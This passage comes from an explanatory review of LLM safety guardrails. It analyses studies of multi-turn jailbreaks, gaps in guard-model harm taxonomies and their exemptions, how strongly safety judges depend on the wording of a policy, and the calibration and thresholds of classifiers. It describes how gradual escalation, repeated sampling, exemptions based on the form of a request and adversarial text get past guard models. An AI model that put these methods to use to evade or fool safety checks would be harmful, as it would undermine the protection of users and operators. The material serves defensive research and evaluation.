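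The model may still track the harm when a request is spread over several turns. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three open models under three kinds of attack and looked for an internal signal that separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The signal became clearer in later turns and was clearest when the model saw the full history. But it was only weakly related to the signal that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the researchers used as a rough measure of refusal.

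These results are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single turns, whereas Husieva and Alvarez found the clearest signal by comparing whole conversations. The model may still contain evidence of harm, but in a form that a single-turn classifier doesn't recognise and that doesn't reliably lead to a refusal. Part of the rise may also have a simpler cause. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages in an attack may state the harmful purpose more openly.

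#### History can help the defender

Some models become more careful as a conversation continues. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) used an automated attacker to pressure two models over four turns, starting from 466 risky medical questions. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers at similar rates on the first turn (34.8% and 31.8%). By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8%, while Claude's had fallen to 4.1%. Claude named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first-turn answers and 38.8% of its fourth-turn answers.

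Sheoran and Hao also gave the full history to a classifier, GPT-4.1-mini instructed to identify the underlying intent. Its accuracy in choosing the right category of harm fell from 95.5% on the first turn to 48.5% on the fourth. But it still detected a risk in most of the attack messages, labelling only 1% to 7% of them harmless.

This result is encouraging but has two limits. The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions in a separate single-turn test, so it may have caught the attacks partly because it flags many inputs, harmful or not. The attack conversations also began with the risky question and continued with open pressure, which made their purpose easier to see with each turn. A conversation that begins innocently gives a model much less evidence of harmful intent.

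### Does the order of the turns matter, or only their number?

A long conversation might weaken a model's refusals simply because it is long, or mainly because of the content and order of the earlier turns. Li and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these explanations, testing the models' own refusals without a guard model.

In the first test, researchers gave four models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench in three ways. First, they asked directly. Second, they repeated the request after each refusal, with minor rewording, up to ten times in the same conversation. Third, they started with safe, related subjects and moved to more sensitive ones over as many as ten turns. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

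| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the gradual conversation raised it by 39 to 62, so length alone can't explain the difference. But the two conversations differ in more than their organisation. The repeated requests met with refusals, and a model that has just refused several times may be more likely to refuse again.

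The second experiment compared three arrangements of preliminary questions, in which the questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in a mixed order. The researchers asked the same number of these questions before each of 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
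| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues say that the rising order did best on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied with another arrangement. On Qwen2, Gemma and ChatGLM, it led the next best by two to four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. It had a large lead over both alternatives only on Llama-3, where it was ahead by 17 requests. How a request is organised can matter a great deal, but the effect depends on the model, and a steady rise is not always the cause.

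The second experiment also provides little evidence about hiding a request from a guard model, because its final message states the harmful request openly. Li and colleagues list this attack among the six that a single turn can expose, so a separate check on each message might have stopped it. The experiment does show that earlier turns can weaken a model's own refusal of an openly stated request.

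Another test kept the number of turns at seven and the number of retries the same, but varied how the attacker planned the conversation. Replacing a fixed plan with a language model that adapted to the target's answers raised the success rate from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest target. This shows that attacks of equal length can differ greatly in how often they succeed, but not which part of the planning helped, because the two versions differed in several ways at once.

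### Are several turns just extra attempts?

There is a less elaborate explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks. A model's answers vary, so every turn gives the attacker another chance to get a harmful one. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 10% chance each, ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time. No single attempt has become any more effective.

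*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake extra attempts for a better attack. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

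Chouldechova and colleagues propose comparing every elaborate attack with simply repeating the original request. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies' judges were not identical, and many of the 160 requests didn't clearly break any rule. The 83% is therefore a reason for care in comparing attacks and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often the model gave dangerous help.

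The formula gives 65% only if every request has the same 10% chance. If one request in ten always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would still be 10%, but ten attempts at a request would succeed no more often than one. For a given average, the formula gives an upper limit, and the true figure depends on how much the requests differ. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers changed considerably as the chances of success spread over more requests.

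This matters for the first experiment by Li and colleagues. Their repeated requests were all in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier refusals. They did not test ten fresh attempts, each in a new conversation. If fresh attempts were independent and each had the success rate of the direct request, the success rate under the formula would be up to 98% on Llama-3, nearly 100% on DeepSeek-V3, 72% on GPT-4o and 40% on Llama-3.3-70B. The gradual conversations achieved 96%, 82%, 71% and 44%, respectively. None of these rates clearly exceeds what fresh attempts might achieve, although the real figures for fresh attempts could be much lower.

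Other evidence suggests that the number of attempts matters a lot for some attacks and very little for others. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five multi-turn methods on four models, first with up to 50 exchanges per request and then with at most ten and no fresh starts. Success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points for three of the methods. They changed by at most 7.5 points for the other two, one of which was the gradual attack from the first experiment by Li and colleagues. That attack probably doesn't need many retries to succeed, though even ten exchanges leave room for several.

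Some turns in a successful attack may serve only to find out what works. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that replaying about the last half of an attacker's messages in a new conversation was enough, on average, to make the same progress.

Extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. In the ordering experiment, all three arrangements had the same number of turns, yet success on Llama-3 ranged from 46% to 82%. In the conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, adding history changed how a model represented a fixed answer, with no new attempt. Most likely, earlier turns sometimes change how a model treats a request, and repeated attempts also raise published success rates. Comparing one gradual conversation with the same number of fresh single-turn attempts, using the same requests and the same judge, would separate the two effects.

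A defender needs different evidence depending on which explanation applies. Repeated attempts usually produce several refusals, which a guardrail can detect if they occur in one session but not if the attacker starts a new conversation each time. A gradual conversation may contain no refusals, so the guardrail has to infer where the conversation is heading from turns that the model answered.

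## How does a guardrail's list of harm categories leave gaps?

A guardrail that receives the whole conversation still needs a rule for what counts as harmful. Most guard models use a taxonomy, or list of harm categories. A harmful request can pass because no category covers it, because it fits an exemption, because its category is too coarse to separate it from legitimate requests, or because of the rule's particular wording.

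### What a taxonomy contains

Llama Guard 4 uses 14 categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page about the previous version, 13 of them come from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for the abuse of code interpreters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines each one. The table below groups the categories by what makes content a violation.

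| What makes content a violation | Categories |
|---|---|
| It enables, encourages or excuses an act | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, self-harm |
| It enables the making of a weapon | Indiscriminate weapons |
| It contains material of a certain kind | Specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy, hate, sexual content |
| It is false, or infringes someone's rights | Defamation, elections, intellectual property |
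| It attempts to attack a system | Code interpreter abuse |

Nearly all of these definitions describe content, and none depends on why the user wants it. Burglary, for example, comes under non-violent crimes. A locksmith, a crime novelist and a burglar may all ask how a certain lock fails. The definition only prohibits AI models from producing content that enables burglary, so it gives the guard model no way to treat the three differently.

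The definitions are also rules about what an AI should not write, but the guard model applies them to users' messages too. To check a request, it has to estimate what answer the request would lead to. Meta's standard prompt also instructs it to assess only the last message, with the earlier conversation as context. If the harm comes from several messages combined, the last one may not violate any category.

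Some taxonomies rely even more on topics. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduced a family of guard models from Alibaba, uses 28 categories. Its drug category covers "discussion related to" making, trafficking or abusing illegal drugs, which, read literally, includes a counsellor's questions about addiction. Its category for malicious code also covers discussion of viruses. A definition based on topic catches more disguised requests than one based on what the content enables, but it also flags more honest ones.

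### Harms that no category covers

A guard model that closely follows its list of harm categories will probably let through any harm the list leaves out. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well guard models cover the rules that real organisations publish in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 policies from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, they had language models write examples that broke it and harmless examples on the same subject. The benchmark has more than 100,000 examples, including some conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually.

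The researchers ran 19 guard models on it. The table shows F1 scores for five of them, out of 100.

| Guard model | Social media messages | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
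| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The benchmark has a balance of safe and unsafe examples, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. All 19 guards scored below that on code generation.

Coverage also varied within each area. On rules taken from Instagram's policies, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Almost every taxonomy includes hate speech, but Llama Guard's has no category for identity misrepresentation, and its closest match is fraud.

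A newer version of a guard model can lose coverage as well as gain it. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the F1 score for misinformation on the Instagram rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and slipped to 0.734 in the fourth. The score on the EU AI Act fell much further, from 47.8 in version 2 to 5.3 in version 4. An operator who upgraded without testing the categories that matter to them could easily miss such a drop.

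#### Cautious guards or missing categories?

On social media, the guards flagged an average of only 47.9% of unsafe content (their recall), and an average of 70.1% of the content they flagged was unsafe (their precision). Kang and colleagues call this a conservative bias, meaning that the guards raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful content.

Missing categories could produce the same pattern. A guard that has never learned a category will pass its examples without any trade-off between false alarms and missed harms, and several of the 19 guards flagged almost nothing in some areas. The pattern doesn't hold for every guard. WildGuard's recall on social media messages was 85.1%, and its F1 score implies a precision of about 69%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message might help a guard that is set to avoid false alarms, but would do much less for one that can't detect the harm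 at all.

*POLY-GUARD* has two limits. Language models wrote its examples, so the examples may not resemble what people write, and most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. The guards were also built for different policies, which is why Meta's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, leaves out comparisons with competitors. A low score may mean that a guard misses content its developer never intended it to catch, but an operator who relies on that guard still has the gap.

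Some listed categories are hard to apply because the guard lacks the necessary facts. According to the model card, judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require up-to-date knowledge. The card recommends more complex systems where those harms matter most.

Weakly covered categories may also be easier to attack. Kang and colleagues took examples that five leading guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead them. WildGuard then passed 19.8% of these examples on average, and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian passed 92.8%. In tests based on the EU AI Act, the attacks worked less often for practices the law bans outright than for less strictly regulated ones. The researchers suggest this is because the banned practices have clearer meanings and developers train guards more thoroughly on them.

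### Exemptions that depend on the form of a request

An exemption allows content that would otherwise violate a category. Policies need exemptions because translators and moderators have to work with harmful text, and history lessons have to describe atrocities. For example, the paper's own policy in *SAFETY IS CONTEXTUAL, LLM-JUDGES ARE NOT* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) places a neutral statement that women have historically faced discrimination under violence and hate, but counts it as safe because its severity is low.

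Exemptions for transformation cover translating, summarising or editing text that the user supplies, on the grounds that the user already has the text and the model adds nothing harmful. But a model that edits a text may add details the original lacked. Historical description is exempted on the grounds that an account of past events is too general for anyone to use, but a detailed enough account of a past crime also explains how to commit one.

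An exemption that depends only on the form of the request will also allow these cases. The user chooses the form, so it is weak evidence of their purpose, yet under this rule the guardrail stops checking once it has recognised, for example, a historical question. An intent-aware guardrail may infer the harmful purpose correctly and still allow the request, because the policy permits it.

Such exemptions can't fully explain why the attack by Zhuang and colleagues worked on o1, because it also worked on GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train with deliberative alignment.

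Removing the exemptions would cause the guardrail to flag harmless requests. One policy that Alloula and colleagues tested has no exemptions and treats any mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, even neutral information. Under that policy, asking where to find resources on self-harm is a violation.

A narrower exemption could allow historical description unless the answer gives details that someone could use to cause harm. Llama Guard's crime categories already work roughly this way, since a historical account that enables a crime is still a violation. But a guardrail can't fully apply this rule to the request alone, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

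### Categories too coarse to separate cases

Llama Guard's category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, money laundering, burglary, drug trafficking, unlicensed firearms and malware. An operator serving security researchers may want to allow questions about malware but not about fraud. Turning the category off would allow both, but leaving it on would block much of the researchers' work. The specialised advice category has a similar problem, because questions about side effects and fatal doses are both requests for medical information.

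The same category can also mean different things in different settings. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation on social media differs from one in a personnel department, so their benchmark has separate rules for each setting.

Even a correct label doesn't always determine whether a guardrail should allow an action. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools on a user's behalf. An agent may need to save a phishing email as evidence for an authorised investigation. Saving it is legitimate even though the email is harmful. Jev-Guard therefore treats an "unsafe" label as a warning and decides separately whether to permit the action.

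#### Editing the categories

The obvious way to fix a category that is too broad is to split it. Jev-Guard lets operators edit its policies without retraining the model, so Hu and colleagues tested whether the model would follow the edits by measuring how often it chose the right category for 24 agent actions after each change.

| Change to the categories | Actions classified correctly (of 24) | Accuracy |
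|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 95.83% |
| Add a category | 24 | 100% |
| Rename a category | 20 | 83.33% |
| Split a category | 20 | 83.33% |
| Reverse the order of the list | 18 | 75.00% |
| Merge categories | 16 | 66.67% |
| Delete a category and name a fallback | 12 | 50.00% |

Deleting a category lowered accuracy the most, even though the researchers told the model which label to use instead. Accuracy also fell when they reversed the list, which didn't change what any category meant.

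The model's overall score after the split was high only because the split did not affect 20 of the 24 actions. The other four needed the new, finer categories, and the model got them all wrong. For example, when an agent read a file of passwords, the model labelled the action harmless instead of moving it from the old category, credential access, to the new one for password files. An operator who edits a taxonomy therefore needs to test the cases that the edit should change as well as those it should leave alone.

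With only 24 actions, the true accuracy after a deletion could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, if the actions were independent. A loss of 11 correct answers on the same 24 actions is still too large to attribute to chance. The test also used a single 2-billion-parameter model to judge agents' actions, so it is only indirect evidence about chat guardrails.

Hu and colleagues also edited individual rules and tested Jev-Guard on 60 actions. The edits changed the correct verdict for 30 of them and left it the same for the other 30. Jev-Guard gives two outputs. The first, which labels actions "compliant" or "violation", was right for 21 of the 30 changed cases and all the unchanged ones. The second, which labels actions safe or unsafe, was right for all 30 changed cases but only 24 of the unchanged ones. For example, when the researchers shortened a data retention limit from 90 days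 to 30, the first output missed every new violation, while the second caught them all but also flagged six actions that kept data for a permitted 14 days.

### The wording of the rules

Policies that should produce the same verdicts don't always agree, even within one company. Meta's web page lists making and trafficking narcotics as examples of drug crime, whereas the model card lists creating or using regulated substances. A question about personal drug use therefore matches an example in the model card but not on the web page.

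Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how much a policy's wording matters to safety judges when its meaning stays fixed. These judges are language models that read a policy and a record of what an agent did, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote a base policy by changing its sentence structure, substituting words of equal force, or moving its exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and standards of proof.

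To allow for ordinary variation in the judges' answers, the researchers also ran each original prompt three times. They then calculated:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt runs again

For Claude Haiku 4.5, moving the exceptions changed about 7.1% of verdicts and repeating the prompt (the baseline) changed 0.7%, an excess of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts. The last column below gives the share that changed, without subtracting the baseline.

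| Judge | Sentence structure | Word choice | Position of exceptions | Repeated prompt | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 59.0% |

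Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges. Weng and colleagues report a maximum of 9.1%, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. In one case, the judge labelled an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe every time it was given the original policy. Moving the exceptions changed the verdict to safe, which was correct, even though none of the exceptions applied and the agent's behaviour was the same.

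In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges responded more strongly to changes in a policy's meaning than to changes in its wording alone. Switching to a lenient policy changed 32% to 70.5% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, while no rewrite with the same meaning produced an excess of more than 10.4%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningless and meaningful changes with comparable strength. The judges' sensitivity to wording is a smaller problem, though it could still matter for a system that checks millions of conversations.

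The strongest judge in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than in a second run on the same policy. The researchers still rate it fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and rewrites with the same meaning. Those changes may just be ordinary variation between runs. The result is encouraging, but one strong model isn't enough to show that the problem disappears with scale.

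This evidence is also indirect, because the judges assessed agents' behaviour for benchmarks and did not screen chat messages. An attacker usually can't rewrite a guardrail's policy, so the finding doesn't by itself provide a way past one. It matters more to the operator, who may pick one of several equivalent wordings without knowing which harmful requests it lets through. Different judges tended to change their verdicts on different cases, so a second model might catch some of what the first one missed.

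#### When a guard model ignores the policy

A guardrail can also be too insensitive to its policy. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 language models different definitions of safety and counted how many of their verdicts changed. Three were specialised safety classifiers and the rest were general-purpose models. The models mainly classified users' requests, so their task was closer to a chat guardrail's than the tasks in the tests on agents were.

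Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, which suggests that the models were already applying a standard they had learned in training. The researchers then tried two altered policies. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other was the strict policy that removed the allowance for neutral information. On a set of prompts in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although following the new definitions required changing more than 15%.

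The models could understand the definitions. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any reference to safety, the models followed the altered policies more than twice as well. Most also followed a deliberately absurd policy that banned only ball sports. The difficulty with the altered policies seems to come from a conflict between them and what the models already associate with the word "unsafe".

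Weng and colleagues saw large changes when they relaxed a policy, but they made a different kind of policy change from Alloula and colleagues. Their lenient policy kept the same kinds of risk and altered only how serious a violation had to be. Strict and lenient human labels also disagreed on half of the cases in the main collection, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. Alloula and colleagues changed which content was harmful. Models probably adjust how strictly they judge doubtful cases more readily than they change what they have learned to treat as harmful.

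Some rigidity is useful, since a guard model that accepts any new definition may also accept one from an attacker. But an operator who writes a careful policy, with a narrower exemption or a category the model developer left out, may still get verdicts based on the developer's policy.

### Guard models that read the policy at run time

Some newer guard models apply whatever policy the operator supplies, so the operator can fill a gap by adding a category to the policy. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

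It is less clear how well gpt-oss-safeguard follows several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. A text counts as correct only if the model gives the right label for every policy in the prompt.

The figure can therefore be low even if most of the individual labels are correct. If the errors are independent and the model is right with probability a on each of k policies, its multi-policy accuracy is:

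aᵏ

The 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, or about 93% if there were ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown, as is the balance between missed violations and false alarms.

OpenAI made the larger safeguard model by further training the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5%, so the extra training helped. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal safety reasoner scored 52.2%. All of these models misjudged roughly half or more of the texts on at least one policy.

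OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy is quicker to change, but a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort when a risk is complex and serious.

#### Adding a rule and changing a rule

*YuFeng-XGuard* tested two kinds of policy change separately. One test, set in online shopping, added new rules, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. The other widened or narrowed existing categories. The table gives each model's recall and precision under the revised policy.

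| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

When the rules were new, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed about a third of the violations, but almost everything it flagged was a violation. When existing categories changed, it caught nearly every violation, but nearly half of what it flagged was allowed. If half the items in that test were prohibited, it would have flagged about 88% of the permitted ones. This pattern would fit a model that keeps applying a familiar idea of harm after the policy has narrowed it. An operator who adds an exemption to repair a category could run into this problem.

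Alibaba tried to prevent this when training YuFeng-XGuard. It took texts with known labels and generated new rules that either kept or reversed each label, so the model had to rely on the rule to get the answer right. The method seems to help, but a third of what the model flagged under changed categories was actually permitted. Alibaba also designed both tests, which may favour its own model. Even so, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B did slightly better on most measures when it could reason first.

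#### Does the ability extend to unfamiliar policies?

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, built Roblox Guard 1.0 for Roblox, an online gaming platform used by many children. Roblox's taxonomy has 25 categories, including standard ones such as terrorism and hate speech, and platform-specific ones such as asking for donations or directing users to other sites. The researchers trained Roblox Guard on more than 384,000 examples and kept each source's own taxonomy so that the model would learn to work with different lists of categories.

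Roblox Guard had an F1 score of 79.6% on 2,872 pairs of prompts and answers that policy experts had labelled, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 15.1% for WildGuard and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. Missing categories explain only part of the difference in scores, because many of the violations involved subjects that Llama Guard also lists, including terrorism, hate and sexual content. Roblox probably has much stricter rules on these subjects, as a service for children would.

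The model's success on Roblox's taxonomy came mostly from training on related examples, not from an ability to apply any policy it was given. A language model had generated some of the training prompts from a policy document that contained Roblox's categories. When Nandwana and colleagues trained the model without this synthetic data, its F1 score on Roblox's test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. This casts doubt on their claim that the model can handle new taxonomies without specific tuning.

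The synthetic data also helped with other taxonomies, raising the score on an OpenAI moderation benchmark from 49.2% to 70.3%. Training on a wide range of policies may make a guard model more adaptable, but writing an unusual taxonomy into the prompt may not be enough. The Roblox test is also too small to assess rare harms, with only one example involving intellectual property and five involving scams.

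#### Problems that a written policy leaves open

The operator still has to decide how much policy to give the guard model at once. Hu and colleagues compared two approaches on 128 cases, 50 of them labeled unsafe. When Jev-Guard first selected a relevant policy and read only that one, it let through 27 of the unsafe cases and gave no result for another. With all 73 policies in one prompt, it let through 11, but it took more than three times as long and raised seven false alarms on 36 safe cases, compared with one when it read only the selected policy. The sample is small, but it shows how a system that checks only the policy it selects can miss a violation.

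A policy's wording can also affect a model that reads the policy afresh each time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, advises developers on how to phrase a policy and how long to make it. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning may include statements that don't match the policy, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the rules correctly.

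Another weakness is that the user's text is in the same prompt as the policy. OpenAI tested whether user messages could make its models break an operator's instruction. The larger safeguard model followed the instruction in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, both somewhat worse than the models they came from. The test used the models as chatbots, which is not their intended role, so the rates may differ when they classify content.

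An operator can also write a rule that depends on purpose, such as allowing questions about malware only for defensive work. This closes a gap in the taxonomy, but the guard model still has to infer the purpose from the user's text.

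## How do badly calibrated scores and thresholds leave gaps?

A guardrail can receive the whole conversation, have a category for the harm and still let an attack through, because it blocks only what scores above its threshold. The score may not reflect the danger accurately, or the operator may have set the threshold using data that doesn't resemble current traffic. An F1 score can hide both problems, since it measures a guard model's performance at one threshold on one set of examples.

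### What calibration measures

A guard model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose. With two labels, confidence is never below 50%. The guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its labels are right. For example, labels given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

Nobody can check this on a single message, because a label is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort messages into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

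ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of messages and n_b is the number in bin b. The made-up example below has 100 messages in two bins.

| Bin | Messages | Correct labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 48 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Low confidence | 40 | 30 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10, or 13%. The guard is overconfident in the high bin and underconfident in the low one, but the formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so the two add up. The gap between the overall accuracy of 78% and the overall average confidence of 83% is only 5 points, because the errors partly cancel out.

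### Why a well-calibrated guard can still miss attacks

Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are attacks, and a guard gives every message a 2% probability of being unsafe. It labels them all safe with 98% confidence and is right 98% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it catches no attacks because its scores don't rank them above harmless messages.

A guard that scores every attack 0.40 and every harmless message 0.30 ranks them perfectly but misses every attack at the usual threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.35 would separate them, but it would flag every harmless message if a change in the traffic or the model raised the harmless scores to 0.36.

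| Fault | What goes wrong | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | Confidence misstates how often the labels are right | Rescaling the scores |
| Poor ranking | Some attacks score lower than harmless messages | A better guard model or more evidence |
| Threshold drift | The threshold no longer gives the error rates the operator chose | Setting the threshold again on current data |

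Poor calibration does little harm when an operator sets the threshold by measuring error rates, because that only requires scores that rank cases well. It matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example by keeping the default threshold of 0.5 or sending only low-confidence cases to a reviewer.

### What temperature scaling can repair

The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling. It divides both raw label scores by a constant T before turning them into a probability:

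p(unsafe) = exp(u / T) / (exp(u / T) + exp(s / T))

As before, u and s are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every probability away from it. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples.

| Lead of "unsafe" over "safe" | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.95 | 0.82 |
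| 1 point | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 points | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Temperature scaling can't fix poor ranking, because it changes the probabilities but not their order. If the "harmful" label has a three-point lead for a harmless message and a one-point lead for an attack, the harmless message scores higher at every temperature, so any threshold that blocks the attack also blocks the harmless message. The operator still has the same operating points to choose from, at different threshold values.

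At T = 2, an old score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. If an operator rescales the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.90, the guard now passes everything that used to score between 0.90 and 0.988, because a new score of 0.90 corresponds to an old score of 0.988.

Scores that are well calibrated on a benchmark won't be well calibrated on ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer. If a score of 0.95 accurately means a 95% chance of an attack when half the messages are attacks, the same score means only about a 1.9% chance when one message in 1,000 is an attack.

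### How well calibrated were guard models in 2024?

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. On seven general collections of prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several guards gave most of their labels with at least 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

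The Llama Guard models erred mostly by letting unsafe prompts through. On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the original Llama Guard flagged only 2.4% of the safe prompts but passed 60.9% of the unsafe ones.

Calibration was much worse on a collection of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the ECE of the six guards that could classify prompts. The last two columns show how temperature scaling and contextual calibration affected calibration on the jailbreak prompts. Contextual calibration corrects a guard's general bias towards one label.

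| Guard model | General prompts | Jailbreak prompts | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
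| WildGuard | 14.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

#### Was WildGuard overconfident?

WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts despite its expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Together, these figures rule out overconfidence, the main theme of the paper by Liu and colleagues, as the main cause of that error.

F1 depends on the correctly flagged messages and the total number of errors:

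F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors)

With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of labels can be wrong, a limit reached when every correct label is a flag. A bin's overconfidence can't exceed its share of wrong labels, because confidence stops at 100%. Overconfidence can therefore explain at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points, and underconfidence must explain at least 21.5. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix, where they say that jailbreak prompts leave guards uncertain.

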